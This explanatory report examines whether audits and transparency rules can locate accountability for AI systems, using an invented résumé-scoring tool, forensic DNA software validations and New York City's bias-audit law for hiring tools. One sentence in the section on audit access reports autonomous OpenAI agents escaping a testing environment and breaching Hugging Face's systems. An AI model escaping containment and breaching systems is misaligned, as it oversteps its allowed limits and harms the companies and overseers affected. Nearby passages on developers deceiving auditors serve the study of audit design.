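# Can audits and transparency rules locate accountability for AI systems?

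## What does accountability for an AI system mean, and where can a harm begin?

Accountability for AI systems is the part of AI governance that deals with who must answer to whom when a system harms someone. An AI system here means software that learns patterns from data and turns a new case into a score, a ranking, a recommendation or a piece of text. Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use such systems in decisions about people. When a decision goes badly, the company that built the software (the developer) and the organisation that used it (the deployer) can each blame the other. Two common responses are audits, in which somebody examines a system or the organisation behind it, and transparency rules, which require an organisation to disclose information. Both are called accountability, and how much either can contribute to it depends on what the word means.

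### Answering to a forum

The term "accountability" grew out of bookkeeping. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, traces it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) to 1085, when William I made England's landowners declare their holdings to the crown. Bovens thinks the modern word has become so broad that it resembles "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he proposes a narrow definition that can be checked against the facts. Under this definition, an actor, which can be a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament, a professional tribunal or, in looser arrangements, a group of affected people.

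Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which is what people mean when they praise a company for being open and responsible. A company can have that virtue, or at least a reputation for it, even when nobody is in a position to question the company.

For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates answering to someone from handing over information with no commitment, even if the forum never uses its power. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but can still be very effective at getting people redress. The forum also need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency. Similarly, findings from an AI auditor who has no power over the developer could still lead to consequences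 if a body with that power receives them and can follow them up.

Transparency alone does not meet this definition. It gives a forum information to work with, and Bovens counts it as a prerequisite, but publishing information does not oblige any particular body to read, question or judge it.

In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi apply the model to AI and spell out an element that is easy to forget, the standard against which the forum judges. A developer might explain in full how its software treats different groups of applicants, but a forum with no settled idea of fair treatment could do little with the explanation. Standards also vary between forums. A court asks whether conduct was lawful, while a professional body asks whether it was competent, so an actor can satisfy one and fail the other.

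### Cause, blame and liability

A person can cause a harm without deserving blame for it, and can owe compensation without being at fault. An early edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* uses H. L. A. Hart's notion of causal responsibility, the link between what someone did and what followed. It also uses Joel Feinberg's analysis, in which fault requires causing the harm but also requires that the act made harm inappropriately likely, through intent or negligence, and that the resulting harm was of the kind the act made likely. Legal liability determines who pays or is punished. It usually rests on fault, but under strict liability a company pays without anyone having to prove fault.

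Accountability is the duty to answer for what happened, and it can arise before anyone knows whether there was fault. A company that pays a settlement without explaining what happened has met a liability but has not been accountable. A blameless developer may still owe a full explanation, because those it answers to need one to find out that it was blameless. For much the same reason, Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, advised keeping accountability separate from liability to pay compensation. She argued that people should presume someone is answerable for a malfunction until careful inquiry finds that no one was at fault.

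Novelli and colleagues write that accountability needs scrutiny from outside, while moral responsibility may need only a person's own judgement of their conduct. An engineer who lies awake over a design decision has taken responsibility for it but has not yet accounted for it to anyone else.

### Four stages, and a résumé scorer

Finding where a harm began requires dividing the process that led to it into stages. Programme evaluation, the discipline that judges aid projects and public policies, has a standard set of stages called the "results chain". The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) describes it as running from inputs through activities to outputs, outcomes and impacts. In a vaccination programme, money and staff are inputs, the injections are outputs, immunity is an outcome and lower child mortality is an impact.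 The OECD's definition of impacts includes unintended and negative effects, so the chain can describe harms as well as successes.

For an AI system, the chain has four stages. The input stage covers everything people decide before the system produces a result: its purpose, data, design and target (what it learns to predict). At the output stage, the system produces a score, ranking, recommendation or text. The outcome stage is what somebody does to a person based on that output. The impact stage is the lasting or accumulated effect of many outcomes on people, groups and institutions.

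Here, "input" includes design choices as well as data. The OECD uses the word for resources and treats activities as a separate step, while programmers use it for whatever they feed into a running program. Someone who takes it to mean only data will look for bad records and overlook the decision about what the system should learn from them.

An invented example illustrates the stages. A developer builds a tool that scores résumés. The developer collects ten years of applications from several firms, labels each one by whether the firm hired the applicant, and trains the tool to give high scores to résumés that resemble those of past hires. An employer buys the tool and sets a cut-off of 70 out of 100. Applicants who score lower get a rejection by email. Over six years, one group's share of the employer's workforce falls.

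| Stage | What happens | The choice behind it | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The tool learns from past applications | To treat past hiring as the measure of a good applicant | Developer |
| Output | The tool gives each résumé a score | To accept the scores seen in testing as good enough to sell | Developer |
| Outcome | Applicants below 70 get a rejection | To set the cut-off at 70 and have nobody read the résumés beneath it | Employer |
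| Impact | One group's share of the workforce falls | To renew the tool every year without checking whom it kept out | Employer |

A harm may appear far from where it began, and a rejected applicant sees only the outcome. If past managers favoured one group, the harm began at the input stage and the employer's cut-off passed it on. But suppose the groups' scores differ only slightly, so that a cut-off of 50 would reject both at nearly the same rate while a cut-off of 70 would reject one at a much higher rate. Then the employer's choice of cut-off caused much of the harm. Each rejection might look defensible by itself, with the pattern visible only in workforce figures that no applicant has.

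The OECD's glossary describes outputs as within the control of the team that carries out a project and attributable to it, but does not say this of outcomes or impacts. With the résumé scorer, the developer shapes the output, which is the scores, and the employer decides how those scores affect people, so both can be answerable at once.

### Why nobody steps forward

In 1996 Nissenbaum warned that reliance on computers was eroding accountability, and named four barriers to it: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) examined how machine learning had affected these barriers.

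"Many hands" is the difficulty of finding out who did what when many people contributed. The classic case in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The newer version of *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) lists causes including software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, overconfidence and poor follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

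Machine learning increases the number of people who contribute to a system. One group formulates the problem and gathers the data, another chooses and trains a model, and others evaluate it or monitor it after release. Many developers also start from a pre-trained model that a different company built for general use, which had many contributors of its own. The résumé tool, for example, might be built on a language model whose developers never considered hiring. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing a harm through these layers as a solvable technical problem rather than a limit on what anyone can know.

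Bovens describes one way around the problem, which is for a forum to hold the whole organisation accountable for the collective result and let it sort out internally who did what. This works well enough inside a single firm, but it doesn't determine how the developer and the employer should share responsibility for a rejection, which is partly a matter for liability law.

Bugs are the second barrier. Programmers have long treated them as a natural hazard, and Nissenbaum objected that this makes a person's mistake look like bad luck. Machine learning has made the excuse more plausible, because even a well-built statistical model makes errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is 94% accurate in tests. Its developers can describe every missed tumour as an expected misclassification if it performs as promised, or call the shortfall a bug if it performs worse. Cooper and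 colleagues also include faulty premises under this barrier. The assumption that past hires were the best applicants could be one, and calling its results a bug would hide the fact that a person chose that assumption.

Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because a bullet helps cause the harm but intends nothing. The newer form of this scapegoating blames the mathematics. For example, an error rate of 6% comes to look like a property of the machine, although people decided that 6% was acceptable. Cooper and colleagues also cite a real case, in which Northpointe, the maker of a risk-assessment tool for criminal justice, answered findings of bias by pointing out that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible.

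Moral responsibility ordinarily requires some control over events and some ability to foresee them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the less people can control a complex technology, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for what it does. He called the result a "responsibility gap". If he is right, no one is to blame for some of the harms that learning systems cause. But his argument applies more to blame than to accountability. A developer who could not have predicted a particular score can still explain why it released a tool whose scores it could not predict, and an employer can explain why it let those scores decide applications that no one had read.

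The last barrier, ownership without liability, arises when companies claim strong property rights in their software but use the licence terms to disclaim responsibility for its effects. Cooper and colleagues write that outside suppliers of AI systems refuse to let independent auditors examine their systems, claiming that the workings are trade secrets. They also write that manufacturers shift blame to users, as in accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving feature.

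Cooper and colleagues make a conceptual argument from examples, some of them hypothetical, and do not measure how often any barrier has stopped a court or regulator. In their counter-example, computer scientists mostly traced the unfairness of discriminatory models to biased training data and developed methods to correct for it, though they could have dismissed it as a bug or as inherent in statistics. So the barriers seem to depend in part on which excuses a profession will accept.

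### The instruments and a test for them

A glossary from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan defines an audit as an "independent, objective assurance activity". People use the word more loosely for AI. A developer or deployer may audit its own system or pay a contractor to do so, or an outsider such as a regulator, journalist or academic may examine the system without working for the company. Some audits are output audits, which test the system's results, and others are safeguards audits, which check whether the organisation has and follows the procedures it is supposed to.

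The OECD's definition of an independent evaluation requires both freedom from organisational pressure and full access to information. Each arrangement tends to fall short of this. A company's own staff can have full access but still face pressure from their employer. Outsiders are often free from that pressure but can't get all the information. A contractor may see a great deal but is paid by the company under examination.

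A disclosure duty is a legal duty to give information to the public, customers, affected people or an authority. Redress means the ways a harmed person can have a decision corrected or reversed, or get compensation for it.

Bovens's model and the four stages together give a two-part test for all of these instruments. An instrument must show what went wrong, at which stage, and through whose choice, and it must show this to a forum that can act. Suppose the résumé developer's staff discover that the tool marks one group down because of the hiring records they chose, but the report stays in the company's files. Their report meets the first part of the test but not the second, because no forum knows about it. If a newspaper instead publishes the employer's rejection rates for each group, a regulator can read them but still won't know whether to contact the developer or the employer.

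## What can testing a system's results show about who is responsible?

Rejection rates like those in the newspaper example come from an output audit, which an auditor can do without knowing how the system was built. Such an audit can be very good evidence that a disparity exists, but it is much weaker evidence about whose choice produced it.

### How an output audit works

The auditor starts by choosing a population, meaning the people or cases the findings will cover. For the résumé scorer, this might be everyone who applied to the employer last year, or only the applicants for one job. The choice can change the findings. If two groups tend to apply for different jobs, a figure for the whole firm mixes the tool's effect with differences in how competitive those jobs are.

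The auditor then needs applications to run through the tool, which can be real or invented. Real applications show how the tool treats the people who actually apply, but the auditor usually has to get them from the employer and must know which group each applicant belongs to. Invented applications avoid both problems. A common design uses pairs of résumés that are identical except for one detail, such as the applicant's name or a two-year gap between jobs.

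An auditor can run the applications through the tool or collect its past results. Either method yields scores, or only decisions if nobody will release the scores. Decisions are harder to interpret because they also depend on the employer's cut-off.

Finally, the auditor compares the results. With real applicants, the comparison is between groups. With matched pairs, it is within each pair. Because the paired résumés are otherwise the same, a consistent difference must come from the detail that varied. But pairs only test the details the auditor thought to vary. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that when an audit relies entirely on queries, the design of those queries biases the findings.

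*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) recommends that evaluators decide before a test which results would be concerning. Otherwise they can call any result acceptable.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths threshold

The usual measure for comparing groups in hiring is the impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 400 people from group A and 200 from group B apply to the employer. If 200 people from group A advance, its selection rate is 0.50. If 60 people from group B advance, its selection rate is 0.30, and its impact ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60.

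Auditors often compare this figure with 0.80, the "four-fifths" threshold. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, recounts that history. Under the Guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The Guidelines treat a procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless someone has validated it by the methods they set out.

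A fixed threshold does not account for sample size. In a smaller pool, if 10 of 20 applicants from group A and 3 of 10 from group B had advanced, the ratio would again be 0.60. One more successful applicant from group B would raise it to 0.80, whereas with 400 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, it would take 20 more. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues for replacing fixed thresholds with statistical tests that adapt to the size of each group. For very small groups, such a test may show that there is too little data to reach a conclusion.

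A model can also have a good ratio while applying different rules to people depending on their group. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the two effects cancel out in the totals.

### One ratio, two histories

With 600 applicants, a ratio of 0.60 is unlikely to be an accident. But it could have come about in more than one way, as two versions of the résumé example show. (In both, the developer recommends a cut-off of 60, which replaces the cut-off of 70 used earlier.)

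Suppose the employer keeps the recommended cut-off. As before, the tool learned from past hiring, in which managers rarely chose anyone with a career gap. More people in group B have gaps, perhaps because more of them have taken time off to care for children. The tool gives people with gaps low scores, and 200 people from group A and 60 from group B advance.

Suppose instead that the developer noticed the problem with career gaps and chose a different training target. At the recommended cut-off, 300 of the 400 applicants from group A (0.75) and 132 of the 200 from group B (0.66) would advance, a ratio of 0.88. The developer's manual advises against a higher cut-off because the groups' results then diverge. The employer raises it to 75 anyway because it wants fewer interviews. Again, 200 people from group A and 60 from group B advance.

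| What happened | Ratio at the recommended cut-off of 60 | Cut-off the employer used | Ratio the auditor finds | Who has to explain the main choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training target penalised career gaps | 0.60 | 60 | 0.60 | Developer |
| The employer raised the cut-off against advice | 0.88 | 75 | 0.60 | Employer |

An auditor who has only the numbers of applicants and successes will calculate 0.60 whether the training target or the higher cut-off caused the disparity. If the target caused it, the developer should explain why it treated past hiring as the measure of a good applicant. The employer would still bear some responsibility, since it could have checked the results, but it can't explain a target it didn't choose. If the higher cut-off caused it, the employer should explain why it ignored the advice.

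With better data on results, an output audit can sometimes reveal the mechanism behind a disparity. If the auditor had every applicant's score, they could recalculate the ratio at each possible cut-off. At a cut-off of 60, it would be either 0.60 or 0.88. Comparing the scores of matched résumés with and without a career gap would show the penalty directly.

The scores don't show that the developer recommended 60, that it gave a warning, or that anyone at the employer read the warning. Even a clear penalty for career gaps might come from the developer's training target or from a setting the employer asked for. Different decisions by different people can produce identical results, so an auditor needs other evidence to tell them apart.

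### What more access would add

Casper and colleagues sort audits by what the auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees only the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its intermediate calculations. Grey-box access covers only some of those internal workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, including training data, documentation and the developer's own test findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds interviews with staff, people in charge of particular processes, executives and board members.

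| What the auditor can examine | What it could add in the résumé case |
|---|---|
| Results for chosen inputs | A career gap lowers the score |
| Model internals | Which features of a résumé the tool relies on, including some that nobody thought to vary |
| Training data | Past managers rarely hired people with career gaps |
| Documents | The developer chose past hiring as the target, or recommended 60 and warned against going higher |
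| Staff interviews | Why the employer raised the cut-off, and whether anyone there knew of the warning |

Access to a model's internals adds little when an auditor is measuring a disparity between groups. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models on synthetic data, with differing gaps between two groups, and trained simulated auditors to estimate each gap. They varied the number of queries an auditor could make, from 4 to 100, as well as its access to the model's internals and its computing power. Given enough computing power, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that a gap between groups is a difference between two averages of the model's results, so the results already contain the information the auditor needs.

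Access to the model's internals was much more useful for catching a developer who cheats. In a second experiment, the simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers detected these swaps no better than chance, however many queries they made. Access to the raw score and all the internal layers raised average detection to roughly 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These were tiny models with five input features, so the numbers may not carry over to a commercial hiring tool. But the chance-level result follows largely from logic, because a "yes" alone doesn't show which résumé produced it.

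Neither experiment examined who had made a decision, which documents and interviews can help show. Casper and colleagues write that documentation can show why developers chose one design over another, and that internal test reports can show how they responded to a problem they had found. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), auditors who can see only written procedures can give assurance about what a policy is meant to do, but not about whether it works. The résumé developer's manual, for instance, shows what the developer advised, but an auditor would need the employer's records or interviews with its staff to find out what the employer did with that advice.

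Different parties also hold different parts of the evidence. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outsiders often see real-world behaviour that controlled tests miss, and that no one sees everything. For example, an auditor hired by the developer may never see the employer's emails about the cut-off.

Companies also control much of the access that outside investigators have to their systems. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only external investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their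 report.

### Forensic audits that met the standard

Even auditors with full access to a system's results can design tests that leave out the people who use it. This has happened with probabilistic genotyping software, which helps forensic laboratories judge whether a suspect's DNA is in a sample that may contain DNA from several people. An analyst enters the DNA data and an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software returns a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed than if they did not. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say it has been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

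Before a US laboratory uses such a program in real cases, it must complete a validation study, testing the program on DNA samples, usually from known contributors. In two federal cases, courts excluded the program's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory's study had covered.

Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, treated these studies as audits and compared five of them with ASB 018, a national standard published in 2020. The five reports, all on STRmix, came from laboratories in New York City (which produced two), Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland, and ran to more than 280 pages. The researchers listed every action the standard requires, read each requirement as leniently as possible, and found that all five reports could pass as compliant. They then used the standard's text and an accompanying factsheet to work out what it was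 meant to achieve, and looked for places where the reports fell short of that.

One shortfall was in what the laboratories chose to test. The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case has to estimate. Analysts often get this number wrong. In New York's later audit, they underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several failures to detect a true contributor occurred in samples like these. According to the same New York report, a trained analyst would notice certain errors and rerun the software, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts do this.

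The laboratories also avoided judging their results. Maryland's report described error rates of up to 1.3% for false positives and 16% for false negatives as what the laboratory expected, though it had never stated in advance what level would be acceptable. None of the five laboratories used the observed failures to limit the types of DNA sample the software should handle, though Jin and colleagues consider setting such limits the main purpose of the standard. They blame the standard's wording, because a laboratory can "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, as the standard requires, without measuring that effect.

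A defendant may face a false match because the analyst misjudged the number of contributors or because the software erred despite having the correct number. An audit that always supplied the correct number didn't test the analyst's estimate, so it gives a court little help in deciding which happened. In some cases it also isn't clear who did the testing. According to the memo that opens Colorado's report, the software's developer had submitted the summary and data files.

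Jin and colleagues acknowledge limits to their findings. They estimate that around 100 such reports exist but could find only five in the public repository. Three of these predate the standard, and only Maryland's is presented as complying with it. Their lenient reading of the standard shows what it permits, but an accrediting body might be stricter. Two of the researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software.

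### What an outsider can start

The best argument for output audits is that outsiders can often run them without the company's cooperation. A researcher could send matched applications to the employer and count the replies without needing records from the employer or the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and works whatever the model's design. Bogen makes the related argument that outside pressure requires independent investigators, whose scope and findings the company cannot restrict.

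*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also describes black-box results as guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but they may not match if the company knows who is asking. Goyal and colleagues' experiment with swapped answers shows how a developer could mislead an auditor, and Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's behaviour on those tests alone. Auditors can reduce this risk by applying like any other candidate.

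Proof of a disparity can also force someone to explain it. Title VII, the part of US civil rights law that covers employment, has a three-step procedure. The claimant must first identify a particular employment practice that causes the disparity; an imbalance in the workforce is not enough by itself. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative that would have reduced the disparity.

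A ratio of 0.60 would help a rejected applicant from group B with the first step, if the applicant could tie it to the tool or the cut-off. The employer would then have to defend its use of them, and the developer's manual and the emails about the cut-off would become relevant evidence. The audit wouldn't have shown which choice was responsible, but it would have helped bring the question before a court that can demand an answer.

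How much the employer would have to explain is now in dispute. In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel called the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional and concluded that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. On that reading, the employer in the example might end the inquiry by saying that a higher cut-off saves interview time. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face liability for disparities. But the federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind its own interpretive rules under the Guidelines, and its agenda projected final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according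 to the National Law Review. New York City's requirement that employers commission bias audits of hiring tools rests on a separate local law.

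## What happened when New York City required bias audits of hiring tools?

The New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) allows an employer or employment agency to use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Employers must also publish the results, so outsiders can see what compulsory output audits look like in practice.

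### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, if that output substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined when an output does this in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An output qualifies if an employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

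The employer in the résumé example rejects everyone below its cut-off without reading their applications, so the law applies. If a recruiter instead gave the score and the applicant's years of experience equal weight, the employer could use the same tool without an audit.

The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or hold a financial interest in either. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It doesn't have to cover age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

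The employer must post a summary on its website, including the number of applicants in each group, the ratios and the source of the data. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that the tool will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the rules don't require the employer to offer one.

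The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

Neither the law nor the rules set a minimum ratio, and an employer doesn't have to act on a bad result. In DCWP's sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", the ratio for Asian women is 0.33, based on 12 applicants. An employer that published those figures could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites complaints about a missing audit, summary or notice, but not about a low ratio.

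### A measure that ignores the cut-off

For tools that select or classify candidates, the audit compares selection rates. For tools that score candidates, the rules instead use a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This calculation does not use the employer's own cut-off.

This matters in the version of the résumé example where the employer raised the cut-off from 60 to 75 against the developer's advice. Suppose 225 of the 400 applicants in group A and 75 of the 200 in group B score above the median. The groups' scoring rates are 0.5625 and 0.375, so the published ratio is 0.375/0.5625, or 0.67.

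| Where the line falls | Group A above it (of 400) | Group B above it (of 200) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 60, as the developer advised | 300 | 132 | 0.88 |
| Median score, as the rules prescribe | 225 | 75 | 0.67 |
| Cut-off of 75, as the employer chose | 200 | 60 | 0.60 |

The employer would publish 0.67 whether it used a cut-off of 60 or 75. That figure makes the results look worse than they are at 60 and better than they are at 75. Someone reading the audit couldn't tell that the employer had raised the cut-off.

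The median does give a vendor's customers, who may all use different cut-offs, a common point of comparison. The prescribed calculations are also only a minimum, so an auditor could add the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores and reflect how employers use the tools in practice.

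The rules also let employers pool their data. An employer can rely on an audit that uses other companies' applicant data if it contributed some of its own or has never used the tool before. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that had posted it. They found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analyses. Pooling gives an auditor larger samples, but the resulting ratio describes a tool's customers as a group, so it can hide an employer that treats applicants much worse than the others do.

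### Why silence is hard to interpret

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The employers were a random sample from a list made up largely of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates.

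The students and a follow-up survey found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. The sample leans towards professional jobs. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can know whether the roughly 95% of these employers with no posted audit were breaking the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and it provides no formal way to challenge their decision. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might give the tool's score too little weight to be covered. It might also have never heard of the law, or have commissioned an audit and hidden the results.

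Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law. When Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers for the study, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

Whether the law applies depends largely on how much weight an employer gives the score, which outsiders can't see. Two companies could lawfully use the same tool to screen the same applicant, with only one of them publishing an audit. Wright and colleagues recommend extending the law to any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would remove most of the ambiguity, but it would require audits from employers that barely look at the scores.

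### Which results became public

Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.80, the "four-fifths" threshold. The tools may really have produced so few large disparities, but the researchers think it more likely that employers were choosing which audits to publish.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the audit industry. According to Wright and colleagues, who cite this companion study, interviewees said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold. Several audit firms also described clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. These are auditors' recollections rather than a count, but the auditors had seen unpublished results.

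Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad audit private. A rejected applicant or a federal agency could use a low ratio on a company's website as evidence in a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's penalties. The federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement in 2026 may make publication less risky. It also makes a low ratio less likely to have any consequence, although private lawsuits remain possible.

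Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. This figure isn't directly comparable with nine out of 386, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one is low. Still, a fair number of employers and vendors published unfavourable results, so selective publication can't be the full explanation.

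The published ratios are also less certain than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much the missing data could change the ratios by assuming that every unidentified applicant belonged to the group being measured. They then calculated that group's rate twice, once as if all these applicants had succeeded and once as if none had.

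Suppose the résumé audit left out 50 applicants because nobody knew their group. If all 50 were in group B, the group's scoring rate could be anywhere from 75/250 (0.30) to 125/250 (0.50). With group A's rate unchanged, the ratio could range from 0.53 to 0.89, compared with the published 0.67.

By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

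Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too little data from actual use, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such an audit can satisfy a requirement to publish a ratio, but the ratio has no clear connection to how the tool treats real applicants.

The law may still have changed what some employers do. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using the tools even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers ask what their tools do and whether they need them. But employers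 don't have to publish ratios for human recruiters, so nobody knows whether applicants at these companies now get fairer treatment.

### How the city enforced it

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a client note from the law firm DLA Piper.

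DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.) DCWP hadn't used its formal workbook for such investigations or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

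Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the 32 companies came from those lists. Because both reviews examined employers that had already shown some willingness to comply, they provide no evidence about the much larger number that had posted nothing.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but it received very few and hadn't looked into why. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 information line posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. A rejected applicant would also have had trouble complaining about a tool that the employer had never disclosed.

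Accounts differ on how much more DCWP could have done. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. The law's text does not require a complaint before penalties or a court case. The Comptroller's staff found another source of leads by searching federal employment cases and consumer complaints for companies that the law might cover.

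DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because the law makes such evidence very hard to get and DCWP had barely looked for it. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix how it handles complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

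DCWP has since become more active in general. According to *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, the agency has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decision-making one of several early priorities. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

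It isn't yet clear how much of this new capacity will go to Local Law 144. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* describes a division that helped recover $131.5 million for food delivery workers and plans to strengthen enforcement of wage and hour rules. The city council has also ordered a study, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026), of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithmic tools affect employees.

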